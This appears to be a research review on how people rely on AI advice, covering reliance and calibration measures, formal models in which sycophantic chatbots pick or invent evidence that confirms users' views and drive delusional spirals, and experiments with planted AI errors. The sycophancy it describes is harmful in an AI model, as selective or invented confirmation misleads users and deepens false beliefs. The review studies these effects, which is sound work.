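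M(1 − U) / [M(1 − U) + U(1 − M)]

In the earlier example, where the model is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, the model is right in about 79% of their disagreements. The person should therefore accept the model's answer every time, unless something about the particular question favours their own. Their correction rate then falls to zero, even though they have made the best use of what they knew.

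*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* divides the gap between a real person's performance and an ideal person's into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. The paper rejects the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to follow the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, because nobody can do that without already knowing the answer.

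Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions. On 60 of them, visible signs suggest that the AI is reliable, and it is right on 48. On the other 40, it is right on only 12. The best policy is to follow the AI on the 60 and reject it on the 40, which gives 76 right answers, though it still means following 12 wrong recommendations and rejecting 12 right ones. Someone who follows the AI on 60 questions chosen at random gets about 52 right. The shortfall of about 24 is all discrimination loss, and this person needs help judging the AI's answers. Someone who follows the AI on only 30 of the 60 questions where it seems reliable, and rejects it on all the others, gets about 58 right. That shortfall of about 18 is all reliance loss, and this person needs to trust the AI more.

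People often follow AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases it disagreed with the person and was right, but people switched to its answer in only 34% of those cases. In another 13% it disagreed and was wrong, and people kept their own right answer in 80% of those. Per 100 cases, people therefore gained about 7.1 right answers by switching and lost about 2.6, a net gain of 4.5. If they had always switched, they would have gained 21 and lost 13, a net gain of eight.

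Berger and colleagues explain the result with signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell good advice from bad from their general willingness to take advice. Let H be the share of right opposing advice that people accept and F the share of wrong opposing advice that they accept. The standard measures are

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A sensitivity of zero means that people can't tell good advice from bad. A positive criterion means that they are reluctant to accept advice, and a negative one that they accept it readily.

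People accepted 34% of the right advice (H) and 20% of the wrong advice (F). This gives a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a criterion of about 0.63, so they were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to accept either. Someone with the same sensitivity but an equally strong bias toward accepting advice would accept about 80% of the right advice and 66% of the wrong advice. Their net gain would be about eight answers per 100 instead of 4.5, but they would give up more than three times as many of their own right answers.

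*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to people who check AI output, and treats over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient. When a correction rate falls, it is worth finding out whether sensitivity or the criterion has changed. A fall in sensitivity means people have got worse at recognising the AI's errors. A more lenient criterion may be a sensible response to a good model, but not for a judge whose job is to catch the model's errors.

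### Confidence that moves away from accuracy

People can also become more confident than their answers justify. The simplest check is to subtract accuracy from average confidence. If someone goes from 70% confident and 70% accurate to 95% confident and 80% accurate, the AI has improved their answers and made them overconfident by 15 points.

Averages can hide errors that cancel out, so researchers use finer measures such as calibration error and the Brier score, both of which are better when lower. To compute calibration error, they sort answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability of being right and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

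Discrimination here is the ability to tell one's own right answers from one's wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose Ann and Ben each get 70 of 100 questions right. Ann is 70% confident in every answer, while Ben is 95% confident in his right answers and 75% confident in his wrong ones.

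| | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0.26 | 1.0 | 0.17 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but she can't tell which of her answers to check. Although Ben is badly overconfident, a checker could find his mistakes by starting with the answers he rated lowest. Warning Ben to be less confident could improve his calibration, but lowering all of Ann's ratings equally would not help her find her errors. A fall in AUROC is therefore the more worrying sign of drift. It could happen if an AI's fluent support makes people equally sure of right and wrong answers.

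*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports an experiment in which participants became more confident without becoming more accurate. They solved visual puzzles, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. The increase is small, and the scale can't show whether participants were now overconfident, because its ratings don't correspond to known probabilities of being right. Asking participants for probabilities instead would let researchers measure calibration.

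Willingness to say "I don't know" is a useful measure because it records a decision as well as a feeling. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k points and "I don't know" scores zero, people should answer only when their chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% when k is 1 and 75% when k is 3. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that access to wrong AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses.

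People may say "I don't know" less often because the AI told them something they didn't know, so whether the drop is a bad sign depends on how often the extra answers are right. If someone answers 50 questions alone and gets 40 right, then answers 90 with the AI and gets 60 right, only half of the 40 extra answers are correct. With a penalty of k = 1 point per wrong answer, they score 30 both times, and with any larger penalty they score lower with the AI.

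### Satisfaction and trust ratings

Ratings are easy to collect, but users can't report mistakes they haven't noticed. Ratings can also reflect what Jo and colleagues call "false satisfaction". For example, a student who receives a complete solution to a problem set may be delighted with it and learn nothing.

Trust ratings have a similar weakness. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or rely on one they don't trust because they have no choice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who saw explanations written by a language model for visual puzzles rated their trust in the AI 3.95 out of 5 and corrected 16.2% of its errors. People who saw the AI's probabilities for logic questions rated their trust 4.00 but corrected 35.0%. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it shows that trust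 ratings reveal little about whether people catch mistakes.

In both tasks, however, the kind of assistance that people trusted most also had the highest correction rate. So trust ratings may help to compare designs for the same task, but they can't replace a count of the errors people corrected.

### Beliefs without a reference answer

Many of the beliefs people discuss with chatbots, for example about politics or a quarrel with a friend, have no agreed right answer. Researchers can still measure change from a baseline. They ask for a belief before and after the conversation and subtract the change in a group that had no AI:

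(after − before) with AI − (after − before) without AI

The average change in opinion can show that the AI changed people's minds, but not whether it misled them. Someone who moves 20 points after learning an important fact has reasoned well. An average can also miss large effects. If half the participants start on each side of an issue and the AI pushes everyone ten points further towards their own side, the average change is zero. If a model tends to agree with its users, it makes sense to also measure how far each person moves in the direction they already leaned.

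Researchers have a firmer standard when they control what evidence people see, because they can work out how far it should shift people's beliefs. Suppose two explanations are equally likely at first, and people then see a clue that is three times as likely under one as under the other. The probability of the favoured explanation should rise to 75%. If people reach 75% alone but 90% after talking to an AI that has no further information, their belief has drifted by 15 points.

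Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, used a card game with known odds. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's estimate of the probability that it was red, and could change their guess. The researchers compared guesses with the pile's majority colour, so a player who guessed red from a mostly red pile didn't lose credit if the card was black. They also separated players whose first guess was the best one from those whose first guess wasn't, to measure how often the AI's estimate led players to correct a bad guess and how often it led them to abandon a good one.

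In some groups, the researchers deliberately showed players a misleading selection of cards, so a player who reasoned perfectly from those cards could still fail to match the majority colour of the whole pile. Matching that colour is a fair measure of whether the AI was useful, but a test of reasoning should compare people's beliefs with the evidence they had. The method is also limited more broadly because few real disputes have known odds. It can show that an AI distorts how people weigh evidence, but not how far it has distorted their opinion of a politician.

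### Unaided ability

All the measures so far cover people who have the AI or have just used it. Detecting a loss of ability requires a removal test, in which people work without the AI. The effect on ability is the change in the AI group's unaided score minus the change in the comparison group's.

A negative effect can mean that the AI group learned less than the group without AI, or that it lost skill. Suppose both groups start at 60%. If the group without AI improves to 70% and the AI group improves to 64%, the effect is −6 points even though neither group lost skill. If the group without AI stays at 60% and the AI group falls to 54%, the effect is also −6 points, but the AI group has got worse. Studies should therefore report both groups' scores before and after, as well as the effect.

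Raees and Papangelis found that studies of reliance rarely measure loss of skill. Peh and colleagues distinguish effects *with* a technology, which are what people achieve while using it, from effects *of* it, which are what remains once it is taken away. They propose measuring people's understanding with the AI switched off.

Their model of tests that allow AI shows why assisted scores are a poor substitute. Suppose that people who can't do a task themselves simply send in the AI's answer, which is right with probability g. If s is the probability that a person can do the task, their assisted score is

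g + (1 − g) × s

As an AI improves, its users' assisted scores become a weaker measure of what they could do without it. With g at 80%, for example, a fall in s from 60% to 40% lowers the assisted score only from 92% to 88%. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes given earlier, researchers would need about 900 independent judgements per group to detect that four-point fall, but only about 100 to detect the 20-point fall in a test without the AI.

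## Formal models of how an agreeable assistant misleads a careful reasoner

People can weigh evidence correctly and still reach a false conclusion if whoever supplies the evidence picks it to agree with them. Two papers from February 2026 model what happens when a sycophantic assistant picks the evidence for a user who follows Bayes' rule exactly. When she sees new evidence, she multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the evidence is under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. If even this user goes wrong, careless reasoning can't fully explain real users' mistakes.

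### Examples drawn from the user's own hypothesis

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a user who states a hypothesis, h\*. The assistant replies with an example, d, drawn from p(d | h\*), the distribution of examples that would occur if h\* were true. The user doesn't know this, so she treats d as independent evidence about the world and updates her beliefs.

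Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, and the user thinks they are equally likely. An observation x has probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. The only other possible observation, y, has probability 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B. Seeing x raises her belief in A from 0.5 to 0.8, and seeing y lowers it to 0.2.

If she states A, the assistant shows her x 80% of the time, so her belief in A averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 after one round. If she states B, it averages 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. With an even prior, half of all users state each hypothesis, so the average belief in A remains 0.5. If A were true and the assistant drew its examples from the world, belief in A would average 0.68 instead of 0.5 among all users, whichever hypothesis they had stated.

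The same thing happens with any number of hypotheses, provided that users state each one as often as they believe it. The assistant then shows example d with probability Σ p(h\*) p(d | h\*), summed over the hypotheses. This is p(d), the probability that the users themselves gave to seeing d. The average belief in any hypothesis h after the update is therefore

Σ p(d) × p(h | d) = Σ p(d | h) × p(h) = p(h)

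where the sums run over the possible examples. The true state of the world appears nowhere in this calculation, so the average belief can't move towards it.

Individual users still become more certain. On average, a user's belief in the hypothesis she stated is multiplied by

Σ p(d | h\*)² / p(d)

which is always more than one unless h\* predicts exactly the examples she expected anyway. In the example it is 1.36, which takes her from 0.5 to 0.68. If she keeps stating the same hypothesis, the gains build up. After ten rounds of stating A, she will typically have seen x eight times and y twice. Each x multiplies the odds on A by four and each y divides them by four, so she now puts the odds at 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. A user who keeps stating B becomes just as sure of B.

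Each result depends on an assumption that may not hold for real people. Average belief stays the same only if people state hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If everyone thinks A is 60% likely and therefore states A, average belief in A rises to about 74% after one round, which is helpful if A is true and harmful if it isn't. Certainty grows only if the user mistakes illustrations for evidence. If she knew the assistant was only illustrating what she had said, she would learn nothing from x and stay at 0.5.

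### The 2-4-6 experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes the original, in which people choose when to test a triple of their own and when to guess the rule. In the new version, an AI agent supplied further triples after participants stated a hypothesis. The rule was "even numbers". Seeing 8-10-12 would encourage a participant who suspected "numbers that go up by two", although it fits both rules. A random even triple such as 40-6-18 would show at once that the guess was wrong.

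The experiment used GPT-5.1 and had 557 participants in five arms. Of the people who saw random triples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, compared with 5.9% of those who used the default chatbot, which was not instructed to be agreeable. Between the first and third rounds, confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot and by 9.5 points with one instructed to confirm the participant's hypothesis. It fell by 20.6 points with a chatbot instructed to disconfirm the hypothesis and by 56.8 points with random triples, even though most people in the random group never found the rule.

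The confidence results fit the model well, but the discovery results are harder to interpret. Discovery did not differ significantly between confirming and disconfirming feedback, so the evidence that agreement prevents discovery comes mainly from the comparison with random triples. Those triples were also more varied, which may itself have aided discovery. Dropout was uneven across the arms, and the main confidence analysis covers only 512 people, so the groups may have differed in more than the feedback they received.

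The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that the default chatbot made anyone's reasoning worse. People working alone tend to look for examples that fit their guess too, and they might have done no better than 5.9%.

The chatbot also behaved somewhat differently from the assistant in the model. It misled people by choosing among triples that all fitted the true rule, while the model's assistant draws examples from the user's hypothesis whether or not they are true of the world.

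### Delusional spiralling

The Human Line Project, a support group, has recorded almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people confident of outlandish beliefs. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate how this might happen. Their user is unsure about a single yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

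1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side as often as she currently believes it.
2. The bot privately sees two pieces of data. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. With probability π, the bot is sycophantic and reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
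4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the bot is always impartial.

A delusional spiral is a rise over time in the user's belief in the falsehood. The spiral counts as catastrophic if she reaches 99% confidence within 100 rounds. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

Each report multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so to become 99% sure of the falsehood, she needs 12 more reports for it than for the truth. With an impartial bot, the chance of this ever happening is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%. At π = 0.1, the rate of catastrophic spirals in the simulations was already significantly higher than with an impartial bot, and at π = 1 it reached 50%. When π = 1, the bot's replies contain no information about the world, and which side the user becomes sure of depends on the opinion she happened to state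 first.

The model's settings also show where a spiral takes hold. If b is the user's current belief in the truth, the next report supports the truth with probability

π × b + (1 − π) × 0.6

When π is 0.5, this falls below one half once b is below 0.4. If a few unlucky reports push a user's belief below 40%, she will state the false opinion more often, get more support for it and tend to move further from the truth. Above 40%, the same feedback tends to move her towards the truth. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) develops this idea into a model in which belief can switch between two stable states, one of them delusional.

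A bot that tells falsehoods could do harm without being sycophantic, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated one that invented claims at random. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic bot at every value of π above zero. Its inventions don't depend on what the user has just said, so her mistakes don't make it more likely to support them.

### Bots that report only facts, and users who know

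In another simulation, the sycophantic bot could not invent data. It had to report one of its two true pieces of data, but could choose which. Catastrophic spirals became rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot, even at π = 0.1. When the user states the falsehood, at least one of the two pieces supports it 64% of the time. With π at 0.5, the user's belief in the truth has to fall to about 8% under this restriction, instead of 40%, before it tends to keep falling.

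This improvement depends heavily on the bot having only two facts to choose from. With ten, it could find a true fact to support the falsehood 99% of the time, which would make it nearly as dangerous as a bot that makes things up. Real assistants can draw on far more than ten facts about most disputed subjects, so the simulation probably understates how much an assistant could mislead a trusting user by choosing which true facts to present.

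The other remedy is to warn the user. The informed user knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, but not how often it does so (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then revises her beliefs about the bot and the question together. If the bot is very sycophantic, she notices that its replies follow her own opinions and discounts them, so her belief stays near 50%. Moderate sycophancy is harder to detect. Catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, and became less common from 0.6 upwards.

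But they were rare throughout. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, notes that the chart's axis for informed users stops at 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users. This follows from a general result in probability that someone who starts at even odds and correctly understands how the evidence reaches her can become 99% sure of a falsehood no more than about 1% of the time. The informed user has everything right except the exact value of π, so her rate can exceed 1% for some values of π, but not on average over all the values she considered possible.

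The large effects therefore occur in the naive user, who calculates perfectly but is wrong about the bot. The claim "even in ideal Bayesians" also holds for the informed user, though the danger to her is small. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small danger could matter for a product with a billion users.

Even with the two remedies combined, spirals were more common than with an impartial bot when π was 0.2 or higher. The facts-only bot misled informed users more often than the bot that made things up, probably because selectively chosen facts are harder to detect than invented ones.

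Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's position to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics. Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and that a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. A prosecutor commits to an investigation that flags all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works, but a flagged defendant is still 50% likely to be guilty, so she convicts all 60. Her beliefs are accurate, and the prosecutor still gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty people.

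### Do real users behave like this?

The simulations assume that the user and the bot influence each other. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for this mutual influence in 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They predicted a user's delusional messages significantly better from both the user's and the chatbot's earlier delusional messages than from the user's alone. Users had a strong but brief influence on chatbots, while the chatbots' influence on users was weaker and lasted longer.

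Over a whole conversation, the chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the largest effect. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. Chandra and colleagues' model omits this effect because its bot reacts only to the user's latest statement, so delusions may be harder to reverse in real conversations than in simulated ones.

The logs do not prove that chatbots cause delusions. A user's worsening mental state could shape both what the user writes and how the chatbot replies, and many of the logs came from a group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Mehta and colleagues say that an experiment would be the best test but would be unethical.

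The best evidence against the pessimistic models comes from an experiment on ordinary decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided without a chat or first talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes. With its ordinary instructions, the chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than without a chat, and errors on tasks with a correct answer were 0.12 lower. The gap should have grown if people had taken the chatbot's considerations at face value, and 82% of 249 experts surveyed had predicted that it would.

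Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which the assistant has real information but slants it by an amount β towards the user's leaning. Users expect a slant of β̄ and subtract it. If Δ is the initial gap between two users and w is the weight they give to the advice, the gap changes by

w × [2(β − β̄) − Δ]

When users correctly anticipate the assistant's slant, the gap shrinks by w × Δ, however sycophantic the assistant is. When they expect no slant, the gap grows only if β is more than half the original gap. Whether the gap grows in this model depends on how far the assistant's sycophancy exceeds what people allow for. In Batista and Griffiths' model, by contrast, the user allows for none and the assistant passes on no information about the world, so nothing can bring people's views closer together.

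When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the convergence almost disappeared, but people didn't move significantly further apart than without a chat. On tasks with no correct answer, this chatbot raised confidence by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary one. On tasks with a correct answer, it made people no more accurate than the ordinary chatbot did, and the two raised confidence about equally. This somewhat supports the idea that agreement adds certainty without accuracy, though only for the subjective tasks.

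The experiment makes it hard to believe that everyday sycophancy usually drives people to extremes. But three minutes is far too short to test a hundred-round spiral. People may also discount flattery less when the subject is their politics or a personal quarrel, where Cheng (2025) found that sycophantic replies made them more certain they were right.

Users' checking habits may also encourage sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models a company that knows what the user already thinks and a user who decides which answers to check. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company's best policy always includes moving some answers closer to her view. Her seemingly careful habit then lets through errors that match what she already thinks.

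### What a human study would have to measure

To test Batista and Griffiths' model, researchers would need to record each person's hypothesis and how probable they say it is in every round, and to control where the examples come from. One group could receive examples drawn from their own hypotheses, a second could receive examples drawn from the world, and a third could choose their own examples without AI. If the model is right, the first group's confidence will rise just as fast when the hypothesis is false as when it is true.

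Chandra and colleagues' model also requires measuring what users believe about the assistant. After each reply, researchers could ask users how likely the assistant would have been to say the same thing if they had stated the opposite opinion. Someone who greatly overestimates that likelihood resembles the naive user and might benefit from a warning. Someone who estimates it correctly and still becomes too confident is failing to use what they know, and a warning would probably do little to help.

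An experiment could test whether feedback causes the spiral by giving some participants replies the assistant wrote for somebody else. They would see the same mixture of claims, but the claims would not depend on their own opinions. If they drifted as far as participants who received replies to their own statements, the feedback loop could not be the explanation.

Such a study could avoid the ethical problem by using neutral questions with known odds, like the card game described earlier. Measuring the average drift in belief would be more practical than measuring the rate of catastrophic spirals. By the earlier rule of thumb, distinguishing a rate of 1.5% from one of 0.8% would take about 3,700 people per group, each talking to the assistant for up to a hundred rounds.

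## Experiments in which the AI's errors are planted

A planted error is a wrong AI answer that the experimenters chose or arranged. People and models often find the same questions hard, so when a person misses a question that the model got wrong on its own, the cause could be the advice or the question's difficulty. If the experimenters decide at random when the AI will be right, some people get good advice on a question and others get bad advice on the same question, so the difference in their accuracy shows the effect of the advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments of this kind, in which people received wrong advice about mazes or wrong answers to questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test.

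### A flight simulator with a fallible aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students operated a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed marked points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. For half of them, an aid announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

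Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, gives the most complete figures. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figure of 6.0 comes from subtraction, since the bottom two entries in the "Unaided" column differ by the figure the report gives directly for the other events.

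| | Aided | Unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6 events) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aided students missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, while unaided students missed 3% of them. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the map or gauges showed that the instructions were wrong. Over all 100 events, however, the aided students did better than the unaided ones. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, unaided participants outperformed aided ones, which is true of the events on which the aid failed but not of all the events together. By the break-even calculation described earlier, the aid would have done harm overall only if it had been right on fewer than about 80% of events.

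On average, the students estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had let them off-load responsibility followed more of the wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Adding a second crew member, telling students they must check every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made no significant difference. Teaching students beforehand about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

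Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. Afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

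### Trick questions with a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The adapted version had seven reworded questions of this type, each with a tempting wrong answer.

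Participants with AI could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants could ask it as much as they liked, or ignore it.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and 238 had the chatbot, which they opened on slightly more than half of the questions. When they opened it, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Accuracy was 45.8% without AI, 71.0% when the AI was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The last two figures include questions on which people never opened the chatbot.

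The 79.8% figure overstates how often the AI misled people, because the planted error was the answer many would have given anyway. If an unopened chatbot has no effect, the fall of 14.3 points must come from the 52.8% of questions on which people opened it, which means a fall of about 27 points on those questions. So in roughly a third of the cases where people followed a wrong answer, they would otherwise have answered correctly. In the rest, the AI confirmed a mistake they would probably have made alone.

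With AI, confidence rose more than accuracy did. At the end, people without AI rated their confidence in their answers overall at 65.3% on average, and people with AI rated theirs at 77.0%. Accuracy averaged about 51% with AI, only five points higher than without it, because the AI was wrong about half the time. Overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, therefore grew from about 20 points to 26. People who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident, so few of them seem to have noticed how unreliable the AI was.

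### Time pressure, payment and feedback

The second experiment had 485 participants, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per question. Everyone had the chatbot except on one randomly placed question, which served as the unassisted baseline. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without the chatbot and from 51.9% to 38.9% with it. The limit didn't measurably increase how often people followed wrong advice once they had opened the chat (74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it).

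In Shaw and Nave's experiments, accurate AI advice raised people's scores but did not reduce the effect of time pressure. Time pressure lowered scores by 13.5 points both without AI and with accurate AI in the pooled data from all three experiments. Shaw and Nave conclude instead that accurate AI "buffered" the effect of time pressure. When the chatbot was accurate, people who used it at least twice did get 71.3% right under the time limit, far better than unassisted people with unlimited time.

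In the third experiment, 450 people took the test. About half of them received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told after each question whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right ones. They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, though the experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback.

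| | Unassisted | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

However, payment and feedback helped people without AI at least as much. When the AI was wrong, the control group scored about 12 points below its unassisted baseline, and the group with payment and feedback scored about 19 points below its own. The difference between these losses is within sampling error, since each baseline rests on one question per person, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the loss.

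Participants in this experiment rated their confidence after every answer. They were more confident with AI (82.2%) than without it (77.5%), and equally confident whether the AI was right or wrong. Still, each extra ten points of confidence went with 22% higher odds that their answer was right.

### Who follows wrong advice?

Across the three experiments, wrong advice did more damage to people who trusted AI more, and less to people who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test or said they enjoyed effortful thinking. Trust had the strongest association of these three measures, but participants rated it after the test, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

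*Bias in the loop* (2025) reports a similar result. In this experiment, 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task, and their attitude to AI predicted their performance better than their demographic characteristics did. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Requiring people to correct the errors they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions, presumably because flagging an error meant extra work.

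### Questions chosen so that the AI is wrong

In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would be likely to invent an answer. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, gave wrong advice almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer.

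In Study 1a, people could consult the model live, and "I don't know" responses fell from 36% without AI to 6% with it. In Study 1b, which used stored answers from the same model, these responses fell from 44% to 3%. The other three experiments also varied payment. Paid participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
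|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (on request), unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 (on request), paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 (on request), unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 (on request), paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (displayed), unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 (displayed), paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Only Study 2 measured confidence. Without payment, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with AI. With payment, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. Study 2 also had the fewest "I don't know" responses, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for a confidence rating encouraged people to guess.

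It made little difference whether people requested the advice or the researchers displayed it automatically, perhaps partly because nearly everyone wanted it. Unpaid participants in Study 3 asked for advice on an average of 5.27 of the six questions. Payment reduced this to 4.53.

Payment recovered some accuracy but little of the willingness to say "I don't know." In Studies 3 and 4, it closed about a third of the accuracy gap between people with and without AI, but only about 15% of the gap in "I don't know" responses. Based on the Study 3 averages, a paid participant would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about three cents without it, compared with nothing for answering "I don't know" every time.

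Two flaws in the materials affect the accuracy figures. Two of the 18 stored answers, a green turtle and a white football kit with blue trim, match answers that the paper lists as acceptable. This matters little, because someone who copied every answer would still have scored at most 11%. The scoring of a question about a character's vehicle is a bigger problem. The right answer was a Toyota Aygo, but "a car" also counted, so an unassisted person could get credit for a vague guess, while someone who copied the AI's "Fiat 500" was presumably marked wrong. Because one question is worth almost 17 points of the total, this could have noticeably inflated the accuracy gap, but it can't explain why people stopped saying "I don't know".

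### From susceptibility to harm

These experiments measure what happens to people when the AI is wrong. Whether an assistant helps overall also depends on how often it is wrong, and the experimenters chose that rate. The flight aid failed on 12% of events, Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong on about half of its questions, and the film advice was nearly always wrong.

Even so, Shaw and Nave's unpaid participants did slightly better with the chatbot than without it. Based on the first experiment's results, an AI that was right more than about 36% of the time would raise average accuracy. One that was right 95% of the time would raise it by about 23 points if people responded to its answers in the same way. In the group with payment and feedback, the chatbot that was wrong half the time didn't help, with accuracy at 63.3% with it and 64.2% without it. Whether the same chatbot is useful therefore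 depends on how well people would have done alone.

People may check a better AI less and so follow its rare mistakes more readily. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants who learned the right answer after each round adjusted how much they relied on the advisor to match its accuracy within a few rounds. The paper notes that such feedback may be rare outside the laboratory, because people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know.

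The errors were also unusual. GPT-4o gave the tempting wrong answers because the researchers had instructed it to, on problems that nearly half of participants could solve alone. A modern assistant's own mistakes are more likely to occur on problems that its users couldn't solve. Users would find those mistakes harder to notice, but the mistakes would also replace fewer correct answers. The correction rate on planted errors is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on natural ones.

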